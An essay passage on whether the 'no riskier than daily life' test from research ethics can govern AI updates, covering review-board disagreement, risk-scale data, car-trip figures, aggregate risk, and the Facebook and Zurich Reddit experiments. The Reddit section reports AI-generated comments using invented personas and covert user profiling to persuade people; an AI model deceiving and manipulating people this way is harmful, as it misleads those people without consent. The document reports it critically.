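The 62% of chairs who relied on the definition "a great deal" were more likely than those who hardly used it to put the blood draw, the sex survey and electromyography (a test of muscles and nerves) in a higher risk category. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers described minimal risk to the chairs as the risks of daily life and left out routine examinations.

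The three causes need different remedies. Researchers can collect missing data and regulators can define vague words, but a disagreement about values lasts until someone with authority decides whose values the rule will follow.

The paper acknowledges that the survey has limits. The cases were hypothetical, and each chair answered without the colleagues who might normally advise on a procedure, so a whole board might have reached a different view. If the definition has one correct reading, some chairs must have been wrong, but there was no set of correct answers to show which ones. The descriptions were also short, so two chairs may have pictured different clinics, staff or equipment.

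### What real boards do

Review boards disagreed in a similar way over a real study, a trial of oral insulin for children at high risk of type 1 diabetes. According to *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children*, the coordinating centre's board and 13 others approved the trial. The next board objected that the children weren't ill, so it couldn't approve more than minimal risk, and that if they were ill, the sugary drink used in the screening test would be dangerous. The investigator replied that a 35-kilogram child would swallow 61 grams of glucose, less than the 64 grams in a medium orange drink from McDonald's, and provided a statement from the funding institute on what counts as a "condition". The board relented six months after the first submission. The orange drink is a good example of an everyday comparison, but it was chosen by the applicant, who had good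 reason to look for a favourable one.

Lidz and Garverich's *What the ANPRM Missed* (2013), a response to the government's 2011 plan to revise the Common Rule, mentions criticism that boards review multi-site projects inconsistently. The National Research Council cites that article and Shah's survey as evidence of "widespread inconsistency" in applying the minimal-risk criteria. It attributes the inconsistency partly to ambiguous language.

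Boards may also skip the comparisons they are supposed to make. Lidz and colleagues observed 20 board panels at 10 medical institutions as they reviewed 104 studies. According to the summary in *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews, but in half of them they didn't compare risks with benefits.

More recent evidence concerns research that only reuses existing records, which resembles much AI work more closely than a lumbar puncture does. *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk* (2024) reports "fundamental disagreements" among review-board experts about the risks of such research. One expert thought that a study of sensitive records with names attached might exceed minimal risk at "some conservative institutions" but not at others. Researchers at the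 conservative institutions could then be ineligible for a consent waiver that other institutions might grant.

*Institutional Review Board Assessment* (2020) argues that some variation between boards is to be expected, given the ethical problems they must resolve. The consensus conference that discussed the insulin trial opposed rewriting the federal definition, partly because ambiguity protects against inflexible interpretation. This defence is stronger for a board that can ask for changes to a study than for a reviewer who decides only whether an AI system skips review. An applicant seeking such an exemption who can choose among reviewers needs to find only one who is lenient.

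### The eggshell participant

Reviewers can also overestimate risks. The National Research Council found evidence that many boards focus on how bad a harm would be and neglect how likely it is. It borrows the phrase "the eggshell participant" from a 2013 article by Meyer, who complained that boards imagine the most fragile person who could conceivably take part and treat that person's risk as everyone's. As a result, studies that qualify for exemption go through expedited review, and some minimal-risk studies go to the full board. Boards also demand precautions against unlikely harms, and these precautions can spoil a study's scientific value or prevent the study altogether.

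The Council considers it a misjudgment for a board to rate a study above minimal risk because of a very small chance of grave harm. But it is a misjudgment only if daily life carries at least as great a chance of equally grave harm, and boards don't often seem to use data to compare the two, according to the report on the consensus conference.

The older volunteers in SACHRP's exercise example belonged to a group that the researchers planned to enrol, whereas the eggshell participant is merely conceivable. That distinction weakens as the number of people grows. If one person in a million would suffer a crisis after talking to a chatbot, a study of 200 people will almost certainly not include one, but a chatbot with 100 million users will have about 100. It would be wrong to dismiss those users as hypothetical, but assigning their risk to every user would be the error Meyer describes.

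### Agreement among people who rate AI risk

Several studies have measured how far people agree about the risks of AI, but the ones described here didn't ask participants to compare a system with everyday life. *Farsight* (2024) studied a tool that makes developers more aware of possible harms while they build prototypes. Seven raters judged the likelihood and severity of 895 harms, with three raters for each harm. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

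Expertise and training don't necessarily help. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists shared a detailed rubric and first spent 90 minutes practising with it together. Even so, real differences between the responses accounted for only about 16% of the variation in their ratings of the likelihood of harm, and 19% for severity. By convention, anything below 40% is poor. (These figures may exaggerate the disagreement. One psychiatrist's harm ratings averaged more than 4.7 out of 5, and when ratings bunch together, such measures can be low even if raters differ little.)

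In interviews, the three psychiatrists had different priorities for a chatbot. One asked first whether a response could hurt someone, another worried that a safe but cold reply would discourage people from seeking help, and the third gave most weight to the user's culture. The researchers conclude that better measurement wouldn't remove this disagreement. The psychiatrists also rarely rated a response high on likelihood and low on severity, or the reverse, so their ratings barely separated the two, although the Common Rule's definition treats them as distinct.

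Raters agreed much more in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents. Eight people each answered 21 narrow questions about a threat, and the researchers calculated its severity band from the answers. The result matched the original rater's band in 111 of 120 cases. These raters never had to judge a threat's overall severity, because a formula combined their answers. A formula like this can make reviewers consistent, but it also applies its designers' value judgements, including any mistaken ones, to every case.

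Agreement also depends on how hard the cases are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated on a five-point scale how vulnerable different groups were to various AI risks. Consensus meant that 90% of ratings fell within one point of the median. The experts reached it for 81% of the combinations of group and risk they judged "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those they judged "moderately vulnerable", even though consensus is easier to reach in the middle of the scale, where ratings can fall a point on either side of the median. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell et al., 2026) found a similar pattern under EU law. Its five ethics experts all considered a hiring tool high-risk but disagreed about a medical-imaging tool.

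The closest thing to a test on real submissions comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2021 its organisers sent a random tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees without telling the reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that of 882 papers, one committee flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced less than one shared paper, so the flags weren't random, but most flagged papers would have escaped if they had gone only to the other committee. (A review board had approved the experiment after finding its risks no greater than those of ordinary peer review, which is itself an everyday-risk test with a convenient baseline.)

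Whether an ethical concern is raised can depend on one reviewer. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) read 25 review histories of papers flagged at a second conference, ICLR. In most of them, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. The researchers chose these cases for variety, so the proportion may not hold for flagged papers generally.

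### A test for AI reviewers

An AI version of Shah's survey would present the same dozen proposed changes to safety staff at developers, outside auditors and regulators, and ask each person separately whether each change poses more than everyday risk. The changes might include a new model for a spam filter, a longer memory for a companion chatbot and permission for an office agent to send payments. Each reviewer would write down the probability of harm, its severity and the baseline before giving a verdict, so that the researchers could see where reviewers disagreed.

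The test could also separate the causes of disagreement, which Shah's survey couldn't do. One group of reviewers would get only the rule. A second would also get figures for the risks of the change and of daily life, and a third would get those figures plus a precise statement of whose daily life counts. If the second group agreed more than the first, missing data would be part of the problem. Still more agreement in the third group would point to vague wording as another cause. Much of the remaining disagreement would probably come from differences in values.

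Some cases should come in pairs, like the two kinds of lumbar puncture. Reviewers might see the same chatbot update once for average teenagers and once for isolated ones, with the same predicted harm, to test whether they switch to the relative standard. Other cases should be old updates whose effects are now known, with the names removed. These would have correct answers, which Shah's survey lacked, and would show whether company staff underestimate harm more often than outsiders do. A regulator could then repeat the NeurIPS experiment by secretly sending a tenth of real applications to two reviewers.

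The level of agreement would depend largely on which cases the researchers chose. Reviewers would probably agree about a spam filter and about an agent that controls a power station, so a test full of such cases would produce a high average. The researchers should therefore take most of the cases from near the threshold and report agreement for each one separately, as Shah and colleagues did for each procedure.

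## Measuring everyday risk and applying the numbers to an AI update

A reviewer can compare the risks of an AI update with those of daily life only if somebody has measured how dangerous daily life is. Bioethicists at the US National Institutes of Health have twice tried to replace reviewers' intuitions with data. In 2005, David Wendler, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues estimated the risks that healthy children ordinarily face. In 2010, Wendler, Emanuel and Annette Rid proposed a procedure for comparing such risks with those of a research study.

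### The risks of an ordinary childhood

The 2005 paper in the medical journal JAMA found that car trips were the everyday activity most likely to kill a healthy child. For children aged 14 and under, the risk was about 0.06 deaths per million trips, or one death in nearly 17 million. Including sports raises the estimated risk of everyday life further, while a routine health examination carries very little risk of any kind. A threshold based on daily life can therefore be very different from one based on routine examinations.

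The paper also considered narrower baselines. According to California Healthline's *Recent JAMA Study Looks at Risk Standards for Child Enrollees*, which summarises a Washington Post article, one would exclude dangerous extracurricular activities such as sports. Another would use the risks of charitable activities and would fall between the first baseline and the current rule. Binik later criticised the charitable activities standard as too narrow.

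The same summary shows why a risk figure should state the period it covers. It gives the "daily risk" of accidental death for people aged 15 to 19 as one in 100,000. If that were the risk each day, about one in 270 of them would die in an accident every year. It also gives children's risk of going to hospital with an injury as up to one in 250, without stating a period. If that were a daily risk, a child facing the highest risk would go to hospital more than once a year on average. A daily threshold based on these numbers would be far too high.

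### Comparing different kinds of harm

Reviewers who know how often children die in cars still need a way to compare a car crash with an allergic reaction. In *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research*, Rid, Emanuel and Wendler (2010) offer a procedure called the systematic evaluation of research risks. They argue that people tend to judge familiar procedures as safer than they are, and that US boards may have as little as eight minutes to review a new study. Under their proposal, a national or regional committee would evaluate each common procedure once, and local boards would only check whether local circumstances changed the result.

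The committee lists the harms the procedure might cause. It places each harm on a seven-level scale of magnitude and estimates its likelihood. It then compares that likelihood with the likelihood of an equally serious harm in some acceptable everyday activity. If none of the harms is more likely than its everyday counterpart, the procedure passes.

The scale began with five levels and grew to seven after Rid and colleagues consulted 43 experts, among others. A harm's level depends on factors such as how much it hurts, how long it lasts, and how far it stops people from doing what they want with their lives. The table gives examples of each level and the everyday risks that Rid and colleagues used to try out the procedure.

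| Level | Examples of harm | Everyday comparison | Likelihood per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Bruise, mild nausea | A bruise | About 100,000 |
| Small | Headache, common cold | A cold on a given day | 22,000 |
| Moderate | Simple fracture, a month of moderate insomnia | A fracture or dislocation in a surfing contest | 70 |
| Significant | Torn knee ligament with permanent instability | A torn knee ligament at a sports practice | 8 |
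| Major | Loss of a finger, psychotic episode | Loss of a finger on a working day in the service sector | 0.008 |
| Severe | Paraplegia, major depression | Paraplegia from a day's skiing | 0.03 |
| Catastrophic | Death, severe dementia | Death on a "riskier" car trip | 0.2 |

Among everyday activities, driving, sports and work have the best data. Rid and colleagues also argue that driving and sports are acceptable even for people who gain nothing personally, such as someone who drives to a charity event or who dislikes basketball but plays in a charity game.

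They tried the procedure on allergy skin tests, which only 23% of the review-board chairs in the 2002 survey had called minimal-risk. They listed six harms, from the pain of the skin pricks to death. A moderate or severe allergic reaction affects 2 to 5 people in 100,000, below the everyday figures for fractures and torn ligaments, and they found only one report of a death. The skin test therefore passed. But the list left out anxiety, which Shah and colleagues thought might explain the chairs' disagreement, and the figures were for adults, not children.

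Liver biopsy, in which a doctor takes a sample of the liver with a needle, clearly failed. Several of its 18 possible harms are far more likely than their everyday counterparts. Between 160 and 733 patients in 100,000 bleed badly enough to need a transfusion, compared with 70 fractures or dislocations among surfers. Up to 40 in 100,000 die, compared with 0.2 on the car trip.

As these two results show, one harm that is clearly too likely is enough for a failure, but a pass is only as reliable as the list of harms. For a new AI update, the list will probably have gaps because nobody has everyday experience with it yet. A regulator could therefore use the procedure more safely to send updates to review than to exempt them.

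Close cases also depend on which everyday activities the committee picks. By the figures in the table, a procedure with a 0.1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone would pass, but one with the same chance of causing the loss of a finger would fail. This odd result arises because the limit for each level of harm comes from a different activity, and the limit for losing a finger comes from service jobs, where that injury is rare. A day of sawmill work would have given a different limit. The combined baseline is also more dangerous than most people's lives, because few people enter a surfing contest and take a ski trip on an ordinary day.

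In 2012 John Rossi and Robert Nelson argued that the procedure has philosophical problems, as do other methods that promise a definite answer. They concluded that boards shouldn't rely on the procedure alone and preferred a deliberative approach in which reviewers can draw on such methods without treating the result as binding.

The scale gives some support to this view. It puts a psychotic episode on the same level as the loss of a finger, so a company whose chatbot might trigger psychosis would compare that risk with the risk of losing a finger at work. Accident statistics cannot show that the two harms are equally bad. The physicians, nurse and philosopher who assigned harms to levels rarely differed by more than one level, but moving a harm one level, from moderate to significant, cuts its permitted likelihood from 70 to 8 in 100,000.

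Rid and colleagues accept that committees must use judgement to rank harms and choose comparisons. They see an advantage in how the procedure shows whether reviewers disagree about how bad a harm is or how likely it is. This would help AI reviewers too. But the scale includes no examples of social or economic harm, because those depend so much on context. AI reviewers would have to add their own levels for a leaked conversation, a wrongly refused loan or a lost job, with no agreed ranking to start from.

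### How dangerous one car trip is

Car trips are well documented and familiar to most readers, but published estimates of their risk differ widely. Shah and colleagues put a child's risk of death on one rush-hour trip across town at about 1 in 100,000, or 10 in a million. That is about 170 times the figure of 0.06 in a million published a year later, although Wendler was an author of both papers.

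Both figures give a child's risk of death on a single trip, so they seem to measure the same thing. Only the 2004 figure is specifically for rush hour, but heavy traffic could hardly make a trip 170 times as deadly.

Two later papers give figures in between. Rid and colleagues used 2 in a million for a "riskier" trip. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper on trials that deliberately infect volunteers, cites a risk of up to 1 in 300,000 for an ordinary car ride.

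National statistics offer a rough check. US roads had 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles travelled in 2023, according to Insurance Institute for Highway Safety figures reproduced on Likelier's *car crash* page. Dividing each estimate by that rate gives the distance someone would have to travel to run the same risk.

| Source | Kind of trip | People | Deaths per million trips | Equivalent distance |
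|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, 2004 | Rush-hour trip across town | Children | 10 | 800 miles |
| Wendler and colleagues, 2005 | Car trip | Children of 14 and under | 0.06 | 5 miles |
| Rid and colleagues, 2010 | "Riskier" car trip | Adolescents and adults | 2 | 160 miles |
| Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues, 2026 | Ordinary car ride, upper estimate | Not specified | 3.3 | 260 miles |

The distances are approximate, because the national rate covers people of all ages and includes pedestrians. But five miles is a plausible trip across town, and 800 miles is about the distance from New York to Chicago, so the 2004 figure is almost certainly wrong. Its source is *America's Children*, a federal collection of statistics on child well-being. Perhaps someone mistook a yearly death rate for the risk of a single trip.

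Shah and colleagues used their erroneous car-trip figure to criticise the 59% of surveyed review-board chairs who thought a drug study with the same risk of death was too dangerous to approve. By the 2005 figure, the drug was about 170 times as dangerous as a young child's car trip. The chairs had relied partly on intuition, which on this question was more accurate than the figure used to criticise them.

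The choice of figure can also decide whether a real study passes. *Assessing the risks of current COVID-19 challenge trials systematically* (Eyal and Wendler, 2025) concludes that deliberately infecting eligible volunteers with COVID may count as minimal-risk, though the risk would be high for some other groups. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues report that paper's estimate of the risk of death as 1 in 537,634. This is lower than the risk of a car ride if that is 1 in 300,000, but about 30 times higher if it is 0.06 in a million. The 0.06 figure is for children, so it is the wrong comparison for adult volunteers. Still, a reviewer who remembered only "the risk of a car trip" could use either figure, and so either pass or fail the study.

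A threshold also needs a time period. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues ask whether to count everyday risks over a day, a year or a lifetime. They give the lifetime odds of dying in a US car crash as 1 in 95 and the yearly risk of dying on UK roads as about 1 in 40,000. They suggest that lifetime risk may be a suitable comparison for someone who joins a risky trial once, though they are discussing the most risk a consenting adult may take, not what counts as minimal. They also describe 1 in 300,000 as a daily risk, which doesn't fit their lifetime figure. Someone who ran that risk every day for 80 years would have about a 9% chance of dying in a crash, compared with about 1% according to the lifetime odds.

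A rule that exempts any AI update "no riskier than a car trip" would therefore leave the threshold largely undefined. A company could use the highest published figure and cite a respectable journal for it. The regulator would have to publish a number, specify whom it covers and for how long, and correct it if the source proved unreliable.

### An update that reaches 500 million people

Suppose a company updates an AI system with 500 million users, and the update exposes each of them once to the same risk of death as a car trip. The numbers here are illustrations, not estimates for any product. The expected number of deaths is the number of people multiplied by the risk to each. At 0.06 in a million, the update would cause 30 deaths. At 1 in 100,000, it would cause 5,000.

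This total is the update's *aggregate risk*, the harm expected across everyone exposed. The everyday-risk test does not measure it. This rarely matters in medical research, where so few people are exposed that limiting the risk to each person also keeps the total low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* describes such research as exposing a small number of people to a treatment to find out whether it works, before hundreds or thousands receive it. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues cite a review of 276 infection trials between 1980 and 2021, with more than 15,000 volunteers and no reported deaths. Even if each volunteer had run a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the expected number of deaths across all the trials would have been about 0.15.

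With 500 million users, even risks that look negligible add up. Rid and colleagues assume that a likelihood below 1 in 100 million is unlikely to affect anyone's judgement of a procedure, which is reasonable for a skin test. For this update, a 1 in 100 million risk of death for each user would mean five expected deaths. To bring the expected number below one, the company would have to keep each user's risk below 1 in 500 million.

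The company couldn't demonstrate a risk that low before release. If a harm affects nobody in a trial, the true risk could still be as high as about three divided by the number of participants, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that a risk is below 0.06 in a million would therefore take about 50 million people, a tenth of all the users. Hundreds of people in a group that size die of other causes on an ordinary day, so the company would also have to work out whether the update had contributed to any of the deaths. Rid and colleagues classify evidence from more than 1,000 observations as strong, unless it has other weaknesses, but a trial of 1,000 people with no deaths would rule out only a risk of death above about 3 in 1,000.

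People may use an AI system every day, so even a small daily risk adds up. If the update carried the lower car-trip risk on each day of use, it would cause about 11,000 deaths in a year. The company could also make the risk look smaller by choosing a smaller unit. For someone who sends 20 messages a day, the risk per message is a twentieth of the risk per day, though the person is no safer. A rule could prevent this by requiring companies to measure risk over a fixed period, such as a year of typical use. Even then, if a company released an update every week and each caused 30 deaths, the updates could cause 1,560 deaths a year without any one of them failing the test.

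Car crashes mostly happen independently of one another, whereas a faulty update can fail for everyone at once. Suppose an update exposes each of 500 million users to an independent 0.06 in a million risk of death. The number of deaths would almost always be between about 15 and 45. A second update, with the same number of users, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that kills 30,000 people, and otherwise kills nobody. Each user's risk is still 0.06 in a million, and the expected number of deaths is still 30. A regulator would have good reason to treat the second update more cautiously, because a single mistake could overwhelm hospitals and no one could undo it. But both updates would pass a limit on individual risk, and a limit on expected deaths would also treat them the same. A reviewer therefore has to check how the failures are connected.

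Many of the people an update could harm don't use it. A chatbot might help someone defraud a pensioner, or an agent might delete a hospital's records. A review board concentrates on the people who take part in a study. Infection trials can also endanger bystanders, but researchers can protect them by quarantining volunteers, as Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues mention. A company has no equivalent precaution for a user who has already obtained the chatbot's help. If it calculates risk only for users, it leaves out the pensioner and the hospital's patients.

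Rare catastrophes are the hardest case, because daily life contains nothing comparable. The highest level on the scale used by Rid and colleagues is the death or severe dementia of one person, so an event that killed a million people would be on the same level as a single death. An update with a 1 in 20 million chance of killing everyone on Earth would pass, because each person's risk of death would be 0.05 in a million, slightly less than a young child's risk on one car trip. Nobody could check the probability against past events, so the estimate would rest on expert opinion, which Rid and colleagues always class as weak evidence.

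### Whether deaths from cars justify the threshold

A company might reply that society already accepts far greater harm from cars. The Insurance Institute counted 40,901 deaths from US crashes in 2023, and few people want to ban driving. The company could argue that it is therefore inconsistent to worry about 30 deaths among 500 million users of a helpful product.

Almost anything that 500 million people use will play a part in some deaths, so a strict ban on products above a certain total of deaths would penalize products for having many users. A dangerous product with few users would stay legal while a much safer one with many users became illegal. A company could also escape the ban by splitting its product into ten brands.

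But people accept the deaths because cars are useful to them. *What's more dangerous, your aspirin or your car?* (2007) compares the death risks of common drugs with those of work, transport and recreation. Most of the drugs were riskier than the activities, and aspirin was about as risky as cars. The paper concludes that people shouldn't evaluate risks without considering the benefits. A company that defends its update by comparing it with cars is therefore appealing to benefits, which the everyday-risk test doesn't measure.

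Reviewers could perhaps subtract the benefits from the risks first. Wendler's *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* recommends comparing only a study's "net" risks with those of daily life. A treatment has no net risk if its balance of risks and benefits is at least as good as that of the available alternatives, including no treatment. An AI company could similarly argue that its update prevents more deaths among users than it causes. This might well be true of a system that recognises stroke symptoms. The company would still need evidence of the benefit and a fair comparison with the alternatives before skipping review. Benefits to users also wouldn't cancel the harm to the defrauded pensioner.

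Cars are also regulated. *Assessing risk effectiveness and benefits in transportation regulation* points out that the Department of Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency issue most of the US federal regulations meant to reduce premature deaths. The 40,901 deaths occurred despite driving tests, seat belts and vehicle safety standards. They may show that people will tolerate a dangerous product once governments have regulated it, but they are no reason to exempt a product from regulation.

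The comparison also assumes that a common risk is acceptable, although pedestrians never agreed to the risk that drivers impose on them. Any number of companies could use the same argument. If 100 products each caused 30 deaths, each company could truthfully say that its product killed far fewer people than cars, but together the products would have killed 3,000.

The objection about popularity is much weaker if a high total leads to a review rather than a ban. A regulator could require full review whenever the number of people exposed, multiplied by the risk to each over a year, exceeded some limit. A widely used update could still go ahead once the company had shown that it prevented more deaths than it caused. This rule would not cover connected failures and catastrophes, which need separate rules.

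## Experiments on unwitting users of Facebook and Reddit

In two experiments, researchers used automated systems to influence people online without telling them, and defenders of each experiment called its risk minimal. For a week in 2012, Facebook altered the posts its users saw. In 2024 and 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on Reddit. Neither experiment underwent prior review by a board with the power to stop it.

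### A week of altered news feeds

Facebook's News Feed shows users their friends' posts when they open the site. Friends usually write more than anyone can read, so an algorithm chooses what to show. Between 11 and 18 January 2012, Facebook interfered with that choice for 689,003 people who used the site in English. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results in the journal PNAS more than two years later.

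For some users, the system hid friends' posts that contained at least one positive word, and for others, those with at least one negative word. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden whenever the user loaded the feed, though it stayed visible on the friend's own page. For control groups, the system hid a similar share of posts at random.

Software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. When the system hid positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points compared with the control group, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had a similarly small effect in the opposite direction. Kramer, who worked at Facebook, defended the study in a post that NetFamilyNews (2014) quotes. He wrote that people had produced an average of one fewer emotional word per thousand over the following week.

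The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of what psychologists conventionally call small. But these effects are averages, and positive words would have fallen by the same amount whether everyone had written slightly fewer of them or 2 or 3% of people had stopped writing them altogether. The researchers also measured only the words people wrote, so the results can't show whether anyone became seriously unhappy.

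### How the study avoided university review

According to the paper's contributions note, all three authors designed the research, and Kramer alone ran it and analysed the data. Jeffrey Hancock was at Cornell University, and PNAS added in a correction that Jamie Guillory was his graduate student there at the time of the study.

The authors told the journal that Cornell's review board had decided the project did not fall under the university's research protection programme, because Facebook had conducted it "for internal purposes". Cornell later confirmed this. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule. The paper treated Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts when opening an account, as informed consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, published in July 2014, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, defended the decision to publish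 but worried that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

So university researchers helped to design an experiment on hundreds of thousands of people, and no board reviewed it. The law professor James Grimmelmann, on his blog The Laboratorium (2015), calls this "IRB laundering", in which a regulated institution hands enough of the work to an unregulated one to escape review. The division of work between Cornell and Facebook is documented, but any intention to escape review is an inference. Facebook tests its feed all the time and might have run the experiment without Cornell.

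Grimmelmann also argued that companies' experiments on users without review board approval were illegal, and pressed Maryland's attorney general to act. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* replied that this theory would make basic product changes legally risky in all sorts of industries. An AI regulator would have the same problem, because developers routinely compare versions of a product by giving them to different users.

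Researchers could submit experiments on unwitting users to an institutional review board. In 2010, James Fowler of the University of California, San Diego, got his board's approval for an experiment on voter turnout among Facebook users, after arguing that the experiment's minimal risk justified a waiver of consent.

### Meyer's argument from everyday filtering

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer, who complained that review boards worry about an "eggshell participant", argued that the emotion study was minimal-risk too. Facebook filters every feed, so users outside the experiment also saw a selection of posts that might affect their mood. On this view, the experiment replaced one filter with another for a week and added no risk beyond that of an ordinary day on Facebook. Other ethicists supported her response to the study's critics, according to Relias Media's *Special Report*.

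In 2012, nobody knew whether the experimental feed or the ordinary one was worse for users, which supports her case. One theory, which the paper mentions, was that reading about friends' happiness makes people feel worse by comparison. If that had been right, hiding cheerful posts would have helped users.

In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer (2015) extends the argument to what she calls the "A/B illusion". People object when a company gives some customers version A and others version B to see which works better, but they accept it when the company imposes an untested A on everyone. In a post for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2015), she argues that the experiment is sometimes the more ethical choice, even without consent.

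This is a good argument against regulating experiments more strictly than untested launches. A rule would be perverse if it required full review for an AI company's trial on 1% of users but not for an immediate release to everyone. The argument is weaker as a reason to exempt the trial, because version A may be harmful. If the ordinary filter makes some people miserable, comparing the experiment with it makes the experiment look safe and leaves the filter unexamined. As with the relative standard, the comparison allows people who already face a risk to be exposed to more of it. Facebook had also created the baseline risk itself.

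The Skepchick blog post *Facebook's Unethical Research Project* points out that the study might have been much riskier for someone with severe depression. A study this large almost certainly included such people, whom Meyer might call eggshell participants. About 155,000 people in each group posted something that week. If one in twenty of them was depressed, the system hid positive posts from more than 7,000 depressed people. The researchers did not try to find out how these people fared.

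The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014) agrees with the critics that the study fell short on consent, but notes that it attracted scrutiny because Facebook published it. Tests that a company runs to make more money and keeps to itself attract less scrutiny, though they probably pose more risk to users and benefit society less. The US definition of "research" adds to this difference in scrutiny because, as *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study and Fail to Study Their Customers* explains, it excludes work to assure or improve the quality of a company's own products. Most updates to AI systems would count as such work and so go unregulated.

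Even if Meyer was right about the risk, that alone would not have allowed a board to waive consent. The blog Out of the Jungle (2014) lists the other conditions that applied at the time, which were the same as the current ones except that there was none about identifiable data. One was that people be informed afterwards where appropriate, but Facebook's users found out from the news.

### AI-written comments on r/changemyview

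Reddit is made up of separate discussion forums, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. On r/changemyview, which had about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta". The forum bans undisclosed AI-generated comments.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the Zurich team used AI to reply to 1,061 posts there. The team's write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three conditions, to which the system assigned posts at random. In the first, a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) saw only the post. In the second, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 draft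 replies to each post, a model picked the best one, and an account posted it, typically after about 15 minutes.

The personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17%, those from the specially trained model 9%, and human comments 3%. More than half of the posts were later deleted and had to be discarded, which left 478 for the analysis.

Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the team tried to launch 34 accounts, but 21 were soon "shadow-banned", meaning other users couldn't see their posts. The remaining 13 posted about 1,700 comments.

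Many of the comments included invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces one comment each from three made-up people: a man who said an adult had targeted him for sex when he was 15, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and someone who worked at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless.

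*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) quotes the planned instructions to the model, which prohibited "deception and lying about facts and real events" but allowed it to "make up a persona" with past experiences. Willison, a programmer, points out that the invented personas also weaken the main result, because people who invent a suitable life story may win more arguments than people who stick to their own, whether or not they use AI.

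### What the ethics committee advised

The university says a faculty ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 as one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce polarisation "in value-based political discourse". The committee considered this study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

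The researchers did not tell forum members about the experiment until it was over, and they admitted breaking the rule against AI comments. They could ignore the committee's recommendations because these are not legally binding, and the committee has no power to reject a study, according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025). Even so, the team's write-up stated that the committee had approved the study, which a reader would reasonably take to mean the committee was satisfied with the plan.

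Notebookcheck reports that the moderators also accused the team of switching, without approval, from the "values-based arguments" the committee had authorised to personalised ones. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, from the University of Melbourne, similarly describes the study as going beyond what the board had approved. The project's title fits this account, and the write-up confirms that the team profiled users. But neither proves that the plan changed after the review, because a project about value-based discourse could have included personalised arguments from the start.

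If the study's design did change after the original review, that review couldn't have covered one of the study's more intrusive features. AI developers could similarly get an exemption for a general assistant and later add profiles of its users, which the exemption decision hadn't considered.

Responsibility for the study is also in dispute. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university holds the researchers alone responsible, saying that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards. According to the moderators, however, the university had investigated a complaint about the study and given the lead researcher a formal warning. There is no evidence that anyone left to avoid oversight, but the university could say that the study was no longer its own even though the team could cite the university's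 review. Cornell had likewise treated a study as Facebook's after its own researchers helped to plan it.

### How the forum, Reddit and the university responded

The researchers contacted the moderators after the experiment and asked to tell the forum about it. The moderators asked for an apology and a promise not to publish, and at first the researchers refused. The moderators also complained to the university and later published part of its reply, which Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes. The university wrote that the project had produced valuable findings and that its risks, including trauma, were "minimal", so suppressing publication would be disproportionate.

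On 26 April 2025 the moderators told the forum's members about the experiment. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Within days the researchers decided not to publish, and they later apologised. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments. Reddit stepped up its efforts to check that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

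### Was the risk minimal?

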